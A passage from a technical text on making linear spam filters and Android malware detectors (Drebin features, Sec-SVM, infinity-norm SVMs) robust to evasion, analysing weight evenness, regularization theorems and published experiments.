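| SpamAssassin defaults | 0.601 | 97.4% |
| Logistic regression, single | 0.200 | 98.4% |
| Logistic regression, 20 random subsets of 30% | 0.287 | 97.7% |
| Logistic regression, bagging with 20 full-sized samples | 0.206 | 98.3% |
| Support vector machine, single | 0.147 | 98.3% |
| Support vector machine, 20 random subsets of 30% | 0.434 | 96.8% |
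| Support vector machine, 20 random subsets of 80% | 0.207 | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine, bagging with 20 full-sized samples | 0.162 | 98.5% |

The default weights were far more even than any of the learned ones, but they detected less unaltered spam. Averaged over false positive rates up to 10%, they missed 2.6% of it, over 60% more than the 1.6% that logistic regression missed. The evenness of the weights may be only part of the cause, because logistic regression and the support vector machine learned their weights from the same corpus that supplied the test emails. This gave them an advantage over weights that the developers had set for general use.

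In the worst case, the default weights were much more robust than either single classifier. This advantage disappeared when the attacker knew less. Both single classifiers were about as robust as the defaults with the partly reordered list, and more robust with the shuffled list. This fits the earlier argument that even weights help an attacker who has to guess.

The worst case is realistic for anyone who runs SpamAssassin with its defaults, because the project publishes the tests and their weights on its website. If an administrator trains private weights and spammers can't find them out, uneven weights could protect at least as well as the defaults while also catching more ordinary spam. But Lowd and Meek's query attacks show that secrecy can fail when the spammer has an account behind the filter.

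The number of changed tests is also a poor measure of the spammer's effort. Biggio and colleagues changed test outcomes directly, without writing emails that would produce them. A spammer can't necessarily switch the nine text-classifier tests one by one, since they all depend on the same classifier. Adding a few words to an email could change several of these tests, while removing a malformed header might require different mailing software.

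### Why random subsets helped SpamAssassin and bagging did not

The SpamAssassin results were nearly the opposite of those for the text filters. Random subsets made the weights more even in every ensemble, and almost all of these ensembles were harder to evade in the worst case than the single classifier. Bagging barely changed evenness or robustness.

Biggio and colleagues trace the difference to the nine tests that depend on the text classifier, which separate spam from legitimate mail far better than the other 540. A classifier that has all nine puts most of its weight on them. A classifier that receives a random 30% of the tests has only 2.7 of the nine on average, and almost half of such classifiers have two or fewer. They have to put weight on other tests, which raises those tests' average weight. The nine strong tests have zero weight in every classifier that lacks them, so their average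 weight falls.

Larger subsets weaken this effect. A classifier with 80% of the tests has about seven of the nine and can rely on them almost as heavily as a single classifier does. With twenty support vector machines, evenness was 0.434 for subsets of 30%, 0.365 for 50% and 0.207 for 80%.

Bagging changes the emails that each classifier learns from, but every classifier still has all nine strong tests. These tests stand out in almost any large sample, so each classifier gives them heavy weights, and the weights stay heavy after averaging. In the text filters, the useful information was spread over many more words, so the words that looked most indicative could vary from sample to sample, and bagging could even out some of these differences.

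Some ensembles built on random subsets were at least as robust as the default weights when the attacker could change many tests. Their evenness was at most 0.434, compared with 0.601 for the defaults, so a designer could not have ranked the robustness of these filters by evenness alone. With partial knowledge or a shuffled list, only random subsets with the support vector machine gave a significant improvement.

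In Biggio and colleagues' experiments on SpamAssassin, all 18 ensembles built on random subsets of the tests detected less spam without an attack than the single classifier of the same kind. They conclude that random subsets improved accuracy as well as robustness, but these results contradict the claim about accuracy. The loss in detection was usually greater where the weights became more even. An ensemble of 20 support vector machines detected only 0.1 percentage points less spam when each machine used 80% of the tests. When each used 30%, the ensemble detected 1.5 points less, which raised the share of missed spam from 1.7% to 3.2%.

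## Why a cap on the largest weight answers a sparse attacker

Averaging spreads weight across features, but the designer still doesn't know how much an attacker can gain. With robust optimization, the designer first specifies which changes the attacker may make, then trains the detector to do as well as possible against the worst of them. For a linear detector, this amounts to adding a penalty on the weights, and the right penalty depends on how the designer measures the attacker's changes.

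### From a limit on the attack to a penalty on the weights

Suppose an attacker turns x into x − δ, where δ lists the change to each feature, and the absolute changes add up to at most c. The score then falls by w·δ, and

w·δ ≤ |w₁||δ₁| + … + |wₙ||δₙ| ≤ ‖w‖∞ × (|δ₁| + … + |δₙ|) ≤ c‖w‖∞.

Here ‖w‖∞ is the infinity norm, the largest absolute weight. If features can take any value, the attacker gets the full drop in score by using the whole budget on the feature with that weight. The designer can reduce this worst case only by lowering the largest absolute weight.

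Other limits on the attack lead to other penalties. If the attacker's changes have a Euclidean length of at most c, the best attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight and lowers the score by c times the Euclidean length of w. If the attacker can change every feature, but none by more than c, the best attack lowers the score by c times the sum of the absolute weights. The table compares two detectors with two features each, for c = 1.

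| Limit on the attack | Worst drop, weights 4 and 3 | Worst drop, weights 5 and 0 | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute changes add up to at most 1 | 4 | 5 | Largest absolute weight |
| Euclidean length of the changes is at most 1 | 5 | 5 | Euclidean length of the weights |
| No feature changes by more than 1 | 7 | 5 | Sum of the absolute weights |

The more even detector loses less to the sparse attacker and more to the dense one.

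Dense attacks can greatly reduce the accuracy of image classifiers. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to zero when they moved every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in whichever direction hurt the classifier most. Their defence keeps only the largest 2% or so of the coefficients that describe each image. With it, accuracy fell by only about 1% when the attacker ignored the defence and 4% when the attacker took it into account.

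Sparse weights help against this attacker too. For a simple statistical model, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the best linear classifier against dense attacks. This classifier shrinks every weight by the size of the attack and sets any weight smaller than that to zero. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, by Tramèr and Boneh, proves that in another simple model a classifier must give up some robustness to one type of change to gain robustness to another. A designer therefore has to know which attacker to expect before choosing a penalty.

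### The robustness theorem

The inequality covers one sample, whereas training has to balance the losses on many. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let an adversary alter all m training samples on a shared budget. If ‖δᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to sample i, the adversary must keep

‖δ₁‖₁ + … + ‖δₘ‖₁ ≤ c.

The designer wants the w and b with the lowest total hinge loss after the most damaging changes. Provided that no linear detector classifies every training sample correctly, these are exactly the w and b that minimise

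c‖w‖∞ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The proof shows that the penalty equals the most the adversary can add to the total hinge loss. If the adversary uses a share αᵢ of the budget on sample i, the sample's score moves by at most αᵢc‖w‖∞, and its hinge loss rises by no more than that. The shares add up to 1, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖∞. The adversary can always reach this bound because every detector misclassifies at least one sample. That sample's hinge loss rises by as much as its score moves in the wrong direction, so using the whole budget on it raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖∞.

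Suppose the largest weight is 0.5 and the budget is 2. The filter misses a spam email that scores −0.3, which has a hinge loss of 1.3. Changing its heaviest feature by 2 lowers the score to −1.3 and raises the loss to 2.3. The same change would lower the score of another spam email from 3 to 2, where its loss is still zero.

The condition that every boundary leaves some sample on the wrong side can fail when there are many features. Drebin has about four times as many features as Arp and colleagues had apps, so training might separate the two classes perfectly. If it does, the penalised objective is an upper bound on the worst-case loss and may exceed it.

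The theorem also covers other ways of measuring changes. The set of changes the adversary can make to a sample must be bounded, include making no change, and be symmetric, meaning that the adversary can raise a score as far as they can lower it. The objective may include any further penalty on the weights. For changes measured by Euclidean length, the theorem gives a penalty on the Euclidean length of w. The standard machine penalises the square of that length, but this gives the same detectors once the designer adjusts the constant C. Xu and colleagues conclude that standard training implicitly assumes disturbances of the same size in every direction.

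### The infinity-norm support vector machine

The infinity-norm support vector machine minimises ‖w‖∞ + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)). Standard software can solve this as a linear program by introducing one extra variable t, requiring −t ≤ wⱼ ≤ t for every feature j, and minimising t plus C times the hinge loss. (Sec-SVM instead fixes the limits before training.)

This objective penalizes only the largest absolute weight, t. Once t is high enough for one strong word, training can raise the weight of any weaker word to t without increasing the penalty, and does so whenever that lowers the hinge loss. Many weights therefore end up at t or −t, making them equal in magnitude. The standard support vector machine penalizes every weight, and large ones disproportionately, so its weights tend to be less even.

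The theorem doesn't promise that evading this machine takes a given number of changes, because c is a budget for the whole training set. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget deliberately. They argue that a separate budget of c for every sample lets the worst disturbances hit many samples at once, which can raise the penalty's coefficient to as much as mc. They consider that overly conservative, and for random noise it is. Spammers, however, can all attack at once, and a separate budget describes them better. The worst-case loss is then

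Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + c‖w‖∞),

in which a large weight costs nothing on samples whose scores are far enough from the threshold to absorb the attack. This resembles the objective that Globerson and Roweis used against deleted words. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) also uses separate budgets, for dense attacks, and requires every training sample to keep a score of at least 1 on the correct side after the worst change.

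### Sparse models and the octagonal regularizer

A designer may want many weights to be zero. A filter on a phone or an embedded device then stores fewer weights and doesn't need to extract the unused features, and a person can read the model more easily. The usual way to get such a model is to penalise the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty per unit of weight is the same for every feature, so a feature gets no weight if using it would lower the hinge loss by less than it would raise the penalty.

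This penalty matches a dense attacker, but it can leave a detector vulnerable to a sparse one. Suppose a spam email contains twenty suspicious words with a weight of 0.1 each. If a sparse filter keeps only four of them and has to reach the same total of 2, each needs a weight of 0.5. Deleting two words then lowers the score by 1, which would take ten deletions with the original weights.

Sparse weights also limit the evenness measure E₂. If a share s of the n weights is zero, the sum of the absolute weights is at most (1 − s) × n times the largest absolute weight, so E₂ can't exceed 1 − s. A filter with 80% of its weights at zero has an E₂ of at most 0.2, even if all the other weights are equal.

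To balance sparsity and robustness, Demontis and colleagues proposed the octagonal regularizer in their workshop paper on security and sparsity:

(1 − ρ) × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) + ρ × ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1.

The penalty depends only on the sum at ρ = 0 and only on the largest weight at ρ = 1. In between, raising a weight that is below the maximum by 0.1 adds 0.1 × (1 − ρ) to the penalty, while raising a single heaviest weight by 0.1 adds the full 0.1. The weights of weak features can therefore still drop to zero, and the penalty also favors similar weights for strong features. The name comes from the case of two features, where the pairs of weights with the same penalty form an octagon.

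Xu and colleagues' theorem also applies to this mixture, which equals the worst drop in score that an attacker can cause by changing every feature by up to 1 − ρ and distributing a further budget of ρ freely. The designer can therefore treat ρ as a guess about how sparse the attack will be, although in practice they may choose it to keep the model small.

### Spam and PDF malware

Demontis and colleagues tested these penalties on a spam filter with 200 features and a detector of malicious PDF files with 114. For each, they used 500 benign and 500 malicious samples, split evenly between training and test sets, and repeated the experiment five times. They changed more and more features of the malicious test samples and measured average detection at false positive rates up to 10%.

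The infinity-norm machine was the most robust, as the theory predicts for sparse attacks. But each detector was trained on only about 500 samples and used at most 200 features, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage holds for filters with hundreds of thousands of features, where many words occur in only a few emails.

The PDF features are keyword counts, and the attacker could only add keywords. Repeating one keyword would use much of the budget on a single heavily weighted feature, which fits the theorem in one respect. In this setting, the octagonal machine was also more robust than the standard one even though its weights were less even, a result that evenness alone would not predict.

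Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the restriction on the attacker, who could exploit only the negative weights. Suppose one detector has the weights 2, 0, 0, −0.3 and −0.3, and another has 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.5. Their E₂ values are 0.26 and 0.85, so the second is more even. If a malicious file scores 0.5 on both, and the attacker can add each keyword with a negative weight once, evading the first detector takes two additions and evading the second takes one.

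### Attackers who alter only malicious samples

In the theorem, the adversary may alter benign samples as well as malicious ones. But a spammer can't edit other people's legitimate mail and has no wish to get it blocked. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) builds this asymmetry into training by moving only the malicious samples. It derives one support vector machine for a "free-range" attacker, who can corrupt data arbitrarily, and another for a restrained attacker, who is penalized for large changes.

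With a small adjustment, the theorem also covers an attacker who can change only malicious samples. The loss still rises by at most c‖w‖∞, because the argument for that bound applies to any group of samples. The bound is exact if at least one malicious training sample scores 1 or less, since its hinge loss then rises with every drop in its score. If all of them score well above 1, the penalty overstates the increase in loss.

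The cap also no longer needs to be symmetric, since the adversary only wants to lower scores. If the attacker can only add features, the worst drop is c times the absolute value of the most negative weight, so capping positive weights gives no protection and may reduce detection. The infinity norm limits positive and negative weights equally, which protects against an attacker who can add and remove any feature but is stricter than necessary against a more limited one.

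### Binary features and the charge of excessive caution

In the theorem, the adversary can change a feature by any amount, but a word is either in an email or not. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, point out that measures of distance largely coincide for binary features. If an attack flips K features, the absolute changes sum to K and the Euclidean distance is √K, so both measures rank attacks by the number of flips. The largest single change is 1 for every attack, so it can't be used to compare their effort.

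An attacker with K flips can't use them all on one feature. With weights of 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5 and three flips, the infinity norm gives a worst-case drop of 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, but flipping all three features lowers the score by only 4. The gap narrows as the weights become more even. For three weights of 0.5, both figures are 1.5.

The theorem can also describe flips more closely. Suppose the adversary may change each feature by at most 1 and all features together by at most K. The set of allowed changes is bounded and symmetric, and fractional changes don't help the adversary, because K whole flips produce the largest drop in a linear score. The matching penalty is the sum of the K largest absolute weights. For K = 1 this is the infinity norm, and for K = n it is the sum of all absolute weights, the penalty that produces sparse models. A cap on the largest weight is best suited to an attacker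 who can change very few features, and the case for it weakens as the attacker can change more of them.

Even this version gives the attacker too much freedom, because the set allows a word to be either added to or removed from any email. An attacker can actually remove only words the email contains and add only words it lacks.

Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, call models in which the attacker maximises the defender's loss "overly conservative", particularly with the hinge loss, which keeps growing after a sample is misclassified. A spammer stops once the email gets through and gives up if that would take too many changes. The adversary in the theorem can cause all of the added loss by altering a spam email that the filter already misses, which no spammer has reason to do.

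Li and Vorobeychik instead model each malicious training sample as a separate attacker who looks for the smallest change that evades the detector and makes it only if its size is within a limit. The designer anticipates these responses when choosing the weights. To solve this problem, they group the malicious samples into 100 clusters and use mixed-integer programming, which handles yes-or-no choices exactly. Because they measured the size of a change by the sum of absolute changes, they also tested an infinity-norm machine, citing Xu and colleagues. Their own method clearly outperformed it.

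This is evidence that the infinity norm isn't the best defence for binary features when the designer can predict the attacker's behaviour. But the comparison favoured Li and Vorobeychik's exact method, which they trained and tested against the same kind of attacker. That method scales only to dozens of features, so for larger problems they use retraining. They train a detector, add an evading version of each malicious sample to the training data, and repeat until no new evading versions appear. In their experiments, retraining took between 5 and 20 rounds, worked nearly as well as the exact method, and scaled to thousands of features. They report that it remained considerably robust when the real attacker differed from the assumed one.

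Training the infinity-norm machine requires no simulated attacks, and its largest weight sets a minimum number of changes for evasion, whatever the attacker's goal. This minimum counts every flipped feature as a separate change. Li and Vorobeychik also studied spammers who replace a word with an equivalent, such as a version with a few letters changed. One replacement flips two features if the filter has a feature for each version, so it can lower the score by up to twice the largest weight. On Enron emails, such substitutions greatly increased the errors of naive Bayes, support vector machines and a neural network, and the errors rose further when the spammer had more substitutes available.

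## Sec-SVM: bounded weights on Drebin features

Sec-SVM keeps every weight within fixed limits, whereas the infinity-norm SVM penalises the largest weight and lets training determine its size. Demontis and colleagues designed Sec-SVM for Drebin features and tested it in 2017 against attackers with different knowledge and different ways of editing an app.

### The objective

Sec-SVM minimises the standard machine's objective, ½ w·w plus C times the total hinge loss, but allows only weights that satisfy

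lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every feature k.

Here lₖ and uₖ are the lower and upper bounds on the weight of feature k. The constant b has no bounds, since the attacker can't change it. Demontis and colleagues consider the bounds essentially equivalent to an added penalty on the infinity norm, which links Sec-SVM to Xu and colleagues' theorem. They preferred bounds because a designer can set different ones for different features. The problem also stays convex, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

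The bounds do more than trim the heaviest weights. Setting the slope of the standard machine's objective to zero gives the weight of each feature after training:

wₖ = C × (Mₖ − Bₖ).

Mₖ is the number of malicious training apps that contain feature k and score below 1, and Bₖ is the number of benign training apps that contain it and score above −1. (An app that scores exactly 1 or −1 can count as a fraction.) In Sec-SVM, the same formula holds until the weight reaches a bound, where it stays. With C = 1 and an upper bound of 0.5, the weight reaches that bound once Mₖ exceeds Bₖ by 0.5.

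Capping a strong feature's weight also lowers the scores of the malware that contains it. More malicious apps then score below 1 and count towards Mₖ for all their other features, so training raises the weights of weaker features in the same apps. As the bounds tighten, more weights end up exactly at a bound. The resulting detector is dense, with few weights at zero. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity.

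### The training loop

Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, using only some of the training apps for each. Sec-SVM adds a clipping step.

1. Start from random weights within the bounds and a random constant.
2. Pick a random subset of the training apps. Compute the slope of the objective on this subset (a subgradient, because the hinge loss has a kink). For the weights it is w − C Σ yᵢxᵢ, and for the constant it is −C Σ yᵢ, where both sums run over the apps in the subset with yᵢ f(xᵢ) < 1.
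3. Choose a step size and move the weights and the constant against the slope.
4. Set every weight above its upper bound to that bound, and every weight below its lower bound to that bound.
5. Compute the objective again. Stop if it has changed by less than a small tolerance, and otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose C is 1 and the SEND_SMS permission has a weight of 0.4 with an upper bound of 0.5. The subset contains three malicious apps with this permission that score below 1, and one benign app with it that scores above −1. The slope for this weight is 0.4 − 3 + 1 = −1.6. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.16 to 0.56, and clipping lowers it to 0.5.

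Step 4 is a projection, which moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies all the bounds. It takes little computation because each weight has its own interval, so the algorithm can clip each one separately.

The step size has to shrink during training, or the weights keep jumping around the best solution. In the 2017 study, it halved every hundred rounds, and a search in each round tried several multiples of it. Poorly chosen steps can leave training short of the optimum. Biggio and Melis's published code, *CClassifierSecSVM*, starts from zero weights and runs for up to 10,000 rounds by default. It tries up to eight step sizes per round, but setting the tolerance also overwrites the number used to compute them, so with the default settings all but the first are practically zero.

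*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes a separate Sec-SVM implementation, a single-layer neural network with clipped weights, that also had minor convergence problems. The paper attributes the model's lower detection partly to these problems and partly to the defence itself. The weight bounds therefore do not always account for the whole gap between Sec-SVM and a standard SVM.

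### Choosing the bounds

Tight bounds limit what the attacker gains per change but also limit how well the detector can fit the data. Demontis and colleagues chose the bounds that maximised

A + λS.

A is the detection rate at 1% false positives without an attack. S is the detection rate under attack, averaged over limits of 1, 2, 3 and more changed features, up to a maximum. To compute S, they simulated a perfect-knowledge attacker who can add any feature and remove features found in the code. They estimated A and S by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the training apps and testing on the remaining fifth, so that each fifth was used for testing once.

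All features shared one upper and one lower weight bound. The candidates were 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for the upper bound and −0.1, −0.5 and −1 for the lower.

They set λ to 0.01 to avoid sacrificing ordinary detection unnecessarily. Ten percentage points of robustness then count as much as a tenth of a point of ordinary detection. Suppose one pair of bounds gives A = 96% and S = 20%, and another gives 95.8% and 45%. The second pair wins narrowly, because its 25 extra points of robustness are worth 0.25 points of detection and it loses only 0.2. Since S can't exceed 100%, this rule never picks a pair whose cross-validated detection is more than one point below the best on the list.

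The selected upper bound was larger in absolute value than the lower bound, and the largest absolute weight averaged 0.5. On this grid, this suggests an upper bound of 0.5 and a lower bound of −0.1.

In their later tests, Melis and colleagues tuned Sec-SVM without simulating any attacks. They used the same limit for positive and negative weights and chose the limit that gave the highest detection rate at 1% false positives. When results were nearly equal, they preferred the more strongly restricted detector. The limit was typically 0.25.

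### The 2017 study

Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, most of them from the original Drebin collection. They labelled the apps with VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus scanners on a file. An app counted as malicious if at least five scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. This rule leaves out apps flagged by one to four scanners, and these are probably among the hardest to classify.

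They averaged the results of ten runs. In each run they drew 60,000 apps at random, used half to train the detectors, and gave the other half to the simulated attackers who don't have the defender's training data. The remaining 66,944 apps formed the test set. If the random draws kept the overall proportions, about 1,330 of the 30,000 training apps were malicious.

They kept the 10,000 features whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps. Most of them came from the code.

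| Feature set | Selected features | Selected when only the manifest counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | 13 | 21 |
| Requested permissions | 152 | 243 |
| App components | 2,542 | 8,904 |
| Filtered intents | 303 | 832 |
| Restricted API calls | 147 | 0 |
| Used permissions | 37 | 0 |
| Suspicious API calls | 3,029 | 0 |
| Network addresses | 3,777 | 0 |

The experiments compared Sec-SVM with a standard support vector machine (SVM), MCS-SVM, and a version of Sec-SVM restricted to manifest features. MCS-SVM averages 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the training apps and a random 50% of the features. It therefore combines bagging with the random feature subsets that Kolcz and Teo had proposed.

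All the detectors used C = 1, because changing C had little effect on accuracy in preliminary tests. That choice may have put the standard SVM at a disadvantage, since a smaller C penalises weights more strongly and might have made it harder to evade without reducing detection much. When Melis and colleagues tuned C separately for each detector and favoured stronger penalties, they typically chose 0.1 for the standard SVM. In 2017, Sec-SVM was the only detector tuned with an attack in mind.

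### How even the weights became

The largest absolute weight in MCS-SVM was about 1, compared with 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. These figures depend on the scale of the weights, so a fair comparison also needs each detector's total absolute weight. Demontis and colleagues list the features that their attack changed most often, with each feature's share of that total. The heaviest feature's share is at least the largest share listed, so the list gives an upper limit on the evenness measure E₂, which equals 1 divided by the product of n and the heaviest feature's share.

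| Detector | Largest absolute weight | Largest share listed | E₂ is at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard machine | 2.5 | 0.25% | 0.04 |
| MCS-SVM | 1 | 0.19% | 0.05 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.25 |

Rounding in the shares could raise the last figure to 0.29. Averaging more than halved the largest weight but reduced the largest listed share by only about a quarter. Much of the apparent flattening in MCS-SVM may therefore reflect smaller weights overall.

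Demontis and colleagues write that Sec-SVM gives almost all features essentially the same absolute weight. That can't be true of positive and negative weights together, because an E₂ below 0.3 means that the average absolute weight was less than a third of the largest. Different bounds on positive and negative weights would explain the low E₂, with many negative weights at −0.1 and the strongest positive ones at 0.5.

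Equal weights also make a ranking of the features that contributed most to the score less useful for explaining an alarm, because the contributions are so close together. In a Sec-SVM that Melis and colleagues trained, the ten most influential features of a FakeInstaller app each had between 3.39% and 3.51% of the total influence. They included the SEND_SMS permission but also the ordinary INTERNET permission.

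### Detection without an attack

MCS-SVM detected the most unaltered malware, more than 96% at a 1% false positive rate. The standard SVM came second, and Sec-SVM was only slightly behind it. The order was the same when Demontis and colleagues replaced the test malware with about 1,500 samples from two other collections, MalGenome and Contagio. Some of these samples were also in the Drebin collection, so the second test was only partly independent of the first.

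These data support the premise that capping the weights hardly reduces detection. But the study split them randomly, as the original Drebin experiments did, so the small loss applies to familiar malware. It didn't measure how a cap affects detection of families new to the detector.

### Obfuscation with a commercial tool

Some attackers know nothing about the detector and run their malware through software that disguises its code. To imitate them, Demontis and colleagues used DexGuard, a commercial tool for protecting legitimate apps against reverse engineering. They tested four techniques and three combinations of them on the MalGenome and Contagio samples, which produced about 10,500 disguised apps.

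| Technique | What DexGuard does | Effect on Drebin features |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial obfuscation | Gives random names to packages, classes, methods, fields and some app components | Small, since Android's own API calls keep their names |
| String encryption | Encrypts text in the code and decrypts it at run time | Removes network addresses stored as text |
| Reflection | Makes calls indirectly through Java's reflection interface | Small, since the API names stay readable |
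| Class encryption | Encrypts all classes except those needed to start the app | Removes many API calls but leaves the manifest almost intact |

No technique brought any detector's detection rate below 90% at 1% false positives. Class encryption did the most damage. Sec-SVM and MCS-SVM performed similarly, and the standard SVM and the manifest-only detector were usually worse. This ranking fits the argument for flatter weights, because a detector that relies on many features loses less when a tool deletes code features without regard to their weights.

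The test was mild because DexGuard's changes aren't designed to lower the score, and they leave the permissions and intent filters where Drebin can read them. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that stronger encryption and obfuscation can defeat both Sec-SVM and the standard SVM, because they depend on static analysis. They attribute this weakness to the features, not to the learning algorithm.

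### Perfect and limited knowledge

For the targeted attacks, Demontis and colleagues changed the feature vectors of the test malware directly, following the sorted list of weights. They measured detection at 1% false positives as the number of changed features grew to 200.

Under the perfect-knowledge attack, detection fell to 60% after fifteen changes for Sec-SVM and after two for the standard SVM. Demontis and colleagues call this 7.5-fold difference an improvement of about ten times. The ratio is coarse because its denominator is so small. If the standard SVM had taken three changes, the ratio would have been 5. It also applies only at 60% detection, and the advantage may be larger or smaller at other rates.

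Both detectors already missed a few percent of the malware before the attack. Sec-SVM's 60% detection rate after fifteen changes therefore means that roughly a third of the samples it had caught evaded detection by then, and the rest needed more changes.

In the limited-knowledge attack, with a substitute detector trained on the other 30,000 apps, Sec-SVM's detection rate again fell more slowly than those of the other detectors. But Demontis and colleagues list its "unsatisfying performance" against both attackers among its limitations. They recommend retraining often and varying how the defender collects training data, so that attackers can't learn enough about the weights.

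The limited-knowledge attack gives a reason to doubt that retraining alone would help much. The attacker had none of the defender's training apps, but trained on other apps from the same collection and got weights similar enough for the attack to work. A defender who retrains on new apps of the same kind may also end up with weights close to the old ones. Collecting different data is more promising, as long as the attacker can't collect the same data.

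### Why attacks on Sec-SVM remove features

Attacks on the standard SVM and MCS-SVM mostly added features that are rare in malware, while attacks on Sec-SVM mostly removed features that are common in it. The table shows how likely the perfect-knowledge attack was to change some of these features, averaged over different limits on the number of changes.

| Feature | Share of malware with it | Standard machine | MCS-SVM | Sec-SVM | Change |
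|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| getDisplayMessageBody call | 2.40% | 89.60% | 3.99% | under 0.03% | Added |
| USE_CREDENTIALS permission | 0.05% | 65.77% | 67.57% | under 0.03% | Added |
| WRITE_OWNER_DATA permission | 0.52% | 64.76% | 49.23% | under 0.03% | Added |
| getNetworkOperator call | 46.41% | 36.08% | 43.12% | 39.88% | Removed |
| getExtraInfo call | 24.81% | 19.25% | 13.42% | 10.25% | Removed |
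| getSystemService call | 93.44% | under 3.53% | under 0.12% | 11.02% | Removed |

The sorted list begins with removals partly because Sec-SVM's upper bound was set larger in absolute value than its lower bound. Removing a suspicious feature could therefore lower the score by more than adding a harmless one.

The other cause is how common the features are. An attacker can remove a feature only from apps that contain it, so when many features have equal weights, the attack most often removes the ones that most malware contains. For example, 93% of the malware contains the getSystemService call, yet the attack on the standard machine rarely removed it.

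Different bounds for positive and negative weights might also explain why the number of changes grew more than fivefold when the largest weights differed only fivefold. Suppose a malicious app scores 4 above the threshold and has six removable code features with a weight of 0.5 each. Removing all six lowers the score by 3. After that, the attacker can only add features, each of which lowers the score by at most 0.1, so evasion takes at least eleven additions and seventeen changes in total. An attacker who can only add features from the start needs at least 41.

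Counting changes may understate Sec-SVM's advantage here, because removing an API call is harder than adding a permission. The lower bound on the weights makes each added feature less useful to the attacker, which pushes the attacker towards removals. An attacker who can easily add many features at once can still avoid removals, because 41 additions need not take 41 separate edits.

### What enough mimicry does to any detector

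The mimicry attacker ranks features by the same difference in frequency that Demontis and colleagues used to select the 10,000 features. This ranking does not reflect how training divides weight among features that tend to occur together, such as a permission and the API call that needs it. As expected, the attack did less damage than the perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge attacks for the same number of changes.

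It is dangerous when the attacker can make many changes. If altered malware had the same distribution of feature vectors as benign apps, any detector would flag the same share of both, so a detector with 1% false positives would catch only 1% of the malware, regardless of its training. If no group of vectors is more than five percentage points more common among altered malware than among benign apps, a detector with 1% false positives can catch at most 6% of the malware. These limits apply to both linear and nonlinear detectors, since both use only the feature vectors.

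Demontis and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability lies in the choice of features and that designers need features that are harder to manipulate. As evidence, they found that after many changes to malware samples, the average share of features present in each of Drebin's eight feature sets came close to that of benign apps, even though the attacker had removed nothing from the manifest.

Feature vectors can have close averages and still be distinguishable. Suppose half of all benign apps contain two particular calls and the other half contain neither. If half of the altered malware contains only the first call and the other half only the second, the averages match, but a nonlinear detector could still separate the two groups perfectly. The simulated attacker also adds features in the same fixed order to every app, so the altered samples share many additions, and a defender who retrained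 on them might recognise the pattern. To reach the theoretical limit, an attacker would have to vary the additions the way features vary in real apps and hide any remaining signs of malware.

The manifest-only Sec-SVM was meant to make mimicry harder. An attacker can't remove any of its features, so traces of the original malware always remain in the vector. But it caught significantly less unaltered malware than the other detectors. It had no information about the code, and 89% of its features were names of app components. It also didn't prevent mimicry by addition, since an attacker can still add features to the manifest.

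## Bounds set feature by feature, and evenness in nonlinear detectors

Sec-SVM allows separate lower and upper bounds for each weight, but Demontis and colleagues gave all 10,000 features the same pair. Shared bounds limit how much any one change can lower the score, which makes sense if all changes take about the same effort. But if removing an API call takes a day and adding a permission takes a minute, the attacker will add permissions, and the shared bounds let each one lower the score too much.

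### Bounds that follow the cost of a change

Suppose the designer can estimate the effort aₖ of adding feature k and the effort rₖ of removing it. Since attackers gain only by adding features with negative weights or removing ones with positive weights, the designer can pick a constant B and require

−B aₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ B rₖ for every feature k.

No change then lowers the score by more than B per unit of effort, so evasion requires more than f(x)/B units of effort. Bounds of −0.5 and 0.5 on every weight are the special case in which all changes require the same effort.

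For example, suppose adding a permission takes 1 unit of effort, removing an API call takes 10, and a malicious app has a score of 2. With every weight capped at 0.5, the attacker can evade detection by adding five permissions, which takes 5 units. With B = 0.1, adding a permission can lower the score by at most 0.1 and removing an API call by at most 1, so evasion takes at least 21 units.

Applied to Drebin features, Demontis and colleagues' account of how an attacker can edit an app suggests the following bounds.

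| Feature | Adding it | Removing it | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission or intent filter | Easy | Breaks the app | Tight | Loose |
| App component name | Easy | Possible for some components | Tight | Moderate |
| Network address | Easy in unused code | Possible by encrypting text | Tight | Fairly tight |
| API call | Easy in unused code | Hard | Tight | Fairly loose |

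A loose upper bound on permissions helps only if the lower bounds are tight. An attacker can't remove the SEND_SMS permission from malware that needs it, but can offset its weight by adding features with negative weights.

A designer can't easily know how much work it takes to change each feature, partly because that depends on the attacker's tools. DexGuard encrypts all the text in an app's code in one run, so hiding the hundredth network address takes no more work than hiding the first. The work also depends on the defender's feature extractor. If the extractor ignores code that the app never reaches, adding an API call becomes harder, and the lower bound on that call's weight can be looser. A designer who overestimates the work needed to change a feature leaves it with more weight than is safe. Demontis and colleagues tested only shared bounds, so their results don't show how much separate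 ones would help.

### Bounds on features that lose their value over time

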